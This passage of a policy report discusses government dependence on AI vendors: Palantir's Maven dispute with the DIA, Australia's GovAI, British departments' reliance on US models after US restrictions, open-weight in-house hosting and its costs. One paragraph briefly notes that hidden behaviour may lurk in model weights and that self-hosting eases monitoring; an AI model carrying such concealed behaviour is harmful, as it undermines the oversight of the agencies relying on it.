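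Palantir also argues that governments are bad at building such software. In May 2026 it filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had spent eight years developing MARS, a replacement for a Cold War system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Palantir's complaint that the agency was wasting money on an unreliable system and refusing to consider a commercial one. The DIA answered that MARS already consisted mostly of commercial software in a "modular open system architecture", meaning separate parts with published interfaces, so the agency can replace one without changing the rest.

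Palantir wants the contract, so its description of MARS is not neutral. But eight years is a long time, and the delay suggests that an agency can't easily build its own Maven. USAi is weak evidence to the contrary, because building a chat page with a gateway is a much smaller job than combining live intelligence from hundreds of sources.

The Pentagon has options besides choosing between Palantir and MARS. Officers need one screen, but several companies could supply the parts behind it. Palantir already lets other companies' detection software feed into Maven. That allows competition in the layers beneath Palantir's, where the language models are, but not for Palantir's own part. The Pentagon could test its claim to own the interfaces by paying a second company to rebuild one busy workflow from the exported data. The cost and delay would give the Pentagon some idea of what leaving Palantir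 would involve, and a stronger position when the contract ends in 2029.

### Several vendors under one government

Australia's federal platform, GovAI, added models from Google, Nvidia and other companies in July 2026. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* called this a "sizable expansion". Officials now have more choice, and a failure at Google would not necessarily stop their work. But Google and Nvidia are both American, so a US government decision could affect both.

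A disclosure in November 2026 showed that ten of eleven AI tools in Britain's Cabinet Office relied on US companies' models. The count treats a tool that one team tries occasionally the same as one that hundreds of people need every day, and it doesn't show how easily the Cabinet Office could change the model behind each tool. Even if all ten tools could switch between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within minutes, they would still depend on American companies.

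After the US order of June 12 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported concern that Britain relied too much on American technology. The US government then restricted OpenAI's latest models as well. By July 7 a House of Commons committee was citing both restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British department that had chosen OpenAI as its backup for Anthropic would have seen the US government restrict models from both companies within four weeks.

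A small calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose each American vendor has a 5% chance of cutting off a British department in a given year for reasons of its own, and Washington has a 2% chance of restricting all of them. With two vendors, the chance of losing both is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 2.2%

A third American vendor only reduces this to about 2.0%, because the risk from the US government stays the same. The percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever a shared cause is more likely than several separate failures. A backup reduces the risk much more if the US government has no power over it.

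The cloud services underneath create the same dependence. Stan (2026) reports in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that nearly every British public body depends on the big American cloud companies. A department could pick a French model and still run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers.

People disagree about how much this should worry Britain. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) explains that British governments have long expected a close relationship with Washington to guarantee access to the best technology. That expectation has some basis. The June order lasted 19 days and left Anthropic's other models running. For most offices, using a slightly older model for a few weeks would be a nuisance.

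The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, had put the concern differently the year before, writing that "access without enforcement power creates structural vulnerability". On this view, a British department is vulnerable even when the service works, because a foreign company can change the terms without British consent. Owning the gateway partly addresses this, since the department can keep its own logs and refuse requests, but it still can't make an American company explain a change in its model.

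Buying from a domestic vendor protects a country against foreign governments, but an agency may also need protection from sudden decisions by its own government. US agencies lost access to Claude in February because of their own president, even though the vendor and the data centre were American. A British government could just as easily order its departments to stop using a British model.

### Running open weights in-house

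A model with published weights is the only kind of backup a vendor can't withdraw. Once an agency has copied the weights to its own machines, the copy will still run even if the publisher changes its terms for later versions or goes bankrupt. Some of Nvidia's models have public weights, so Australia could in principle run those itself. But a menu that lists them doesn't show whose computers they run on.

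Running a model's weights in-house also lets an agency monitor it in several ways that a gateway to a rented model doesn't. The agency can keep the same version for as long as it likes, log the model's full reasoning and use its own copy as the reference for testing a cloud company's version. But hidden behaviour is as hard to rule out in these weights as in a rented model, so a security agency may reasonably refuse weights from a country it distrusts.

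Britain has started a small programme of this kind. Meta, an American company, contributed $1 million to bring AI experts into government through the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. The law firm CMS describes plans for software that examines images to help councils prioritise road repairs, and for defence tools that work without a network connection. The code will be open, the government will own it, and departments will be able to run and adapt the models themselves. Meta could not switch off a finished tool running on a council's own computer.

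Running a general-purpose model for a whole department costs more than a download suggests. Suppose a department keeps two servers with eight AI chips each, so that one can fail, and each server costs $20 an hour including power and replacement. It also employs two engineers at $200,000 each. The yearly cost is

2 × $20 × 8,760 + 2 × $200,000 = $750,400

Summarizing the long report discussed earlier cost 23 cents through a vendor's API. At that price, the department would have to process about 3.3 million such reports a year, or 13,000 every working day, before its own servers were cheaper. If a cloud company offered the same open model at a tenth of the price, the department would have to process ten times as many. These prices are assumptions, and two servers might not handle that much work with a large model. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that a department with ordinary amounts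 of work won't save money by running its own model.

An in-house model may be worth paying for as insurance against a cut-off. For a department of 10,000 people, $750,400 a year is about $75 per person. The in-house model will probably be weaker than the best commercial one, so the department should decide in advance which work must continue during a cut-off. That might include summarising case files for a court deadline, but not drafting newsletters, which can wait.

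Computing power is the main obstacle at a larger scale. Maven's busiest day would have required machines cleared for secret material to process an average of about 230,000 tokens a second. Stanley said his greatest fear was that the Pentagon's computing capacity would not keep up. The department has asked Congress to fund a network of data centres, called AI Arsenal, that the government would own and contractors would operate. The largest would draw at least 100 megawatts and could train models on classified data.

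A smaller institution that wants an in-house model as a fallback has to use it regularly. If the model sits idle for a year, its prompts will no longer match current workflows, and the engineers who understood it may have left. The gateway can keep the model in use by sending it perhaps 5% of ordinary requests every day. Staff will then discover its weaknesses while a better model is still available.
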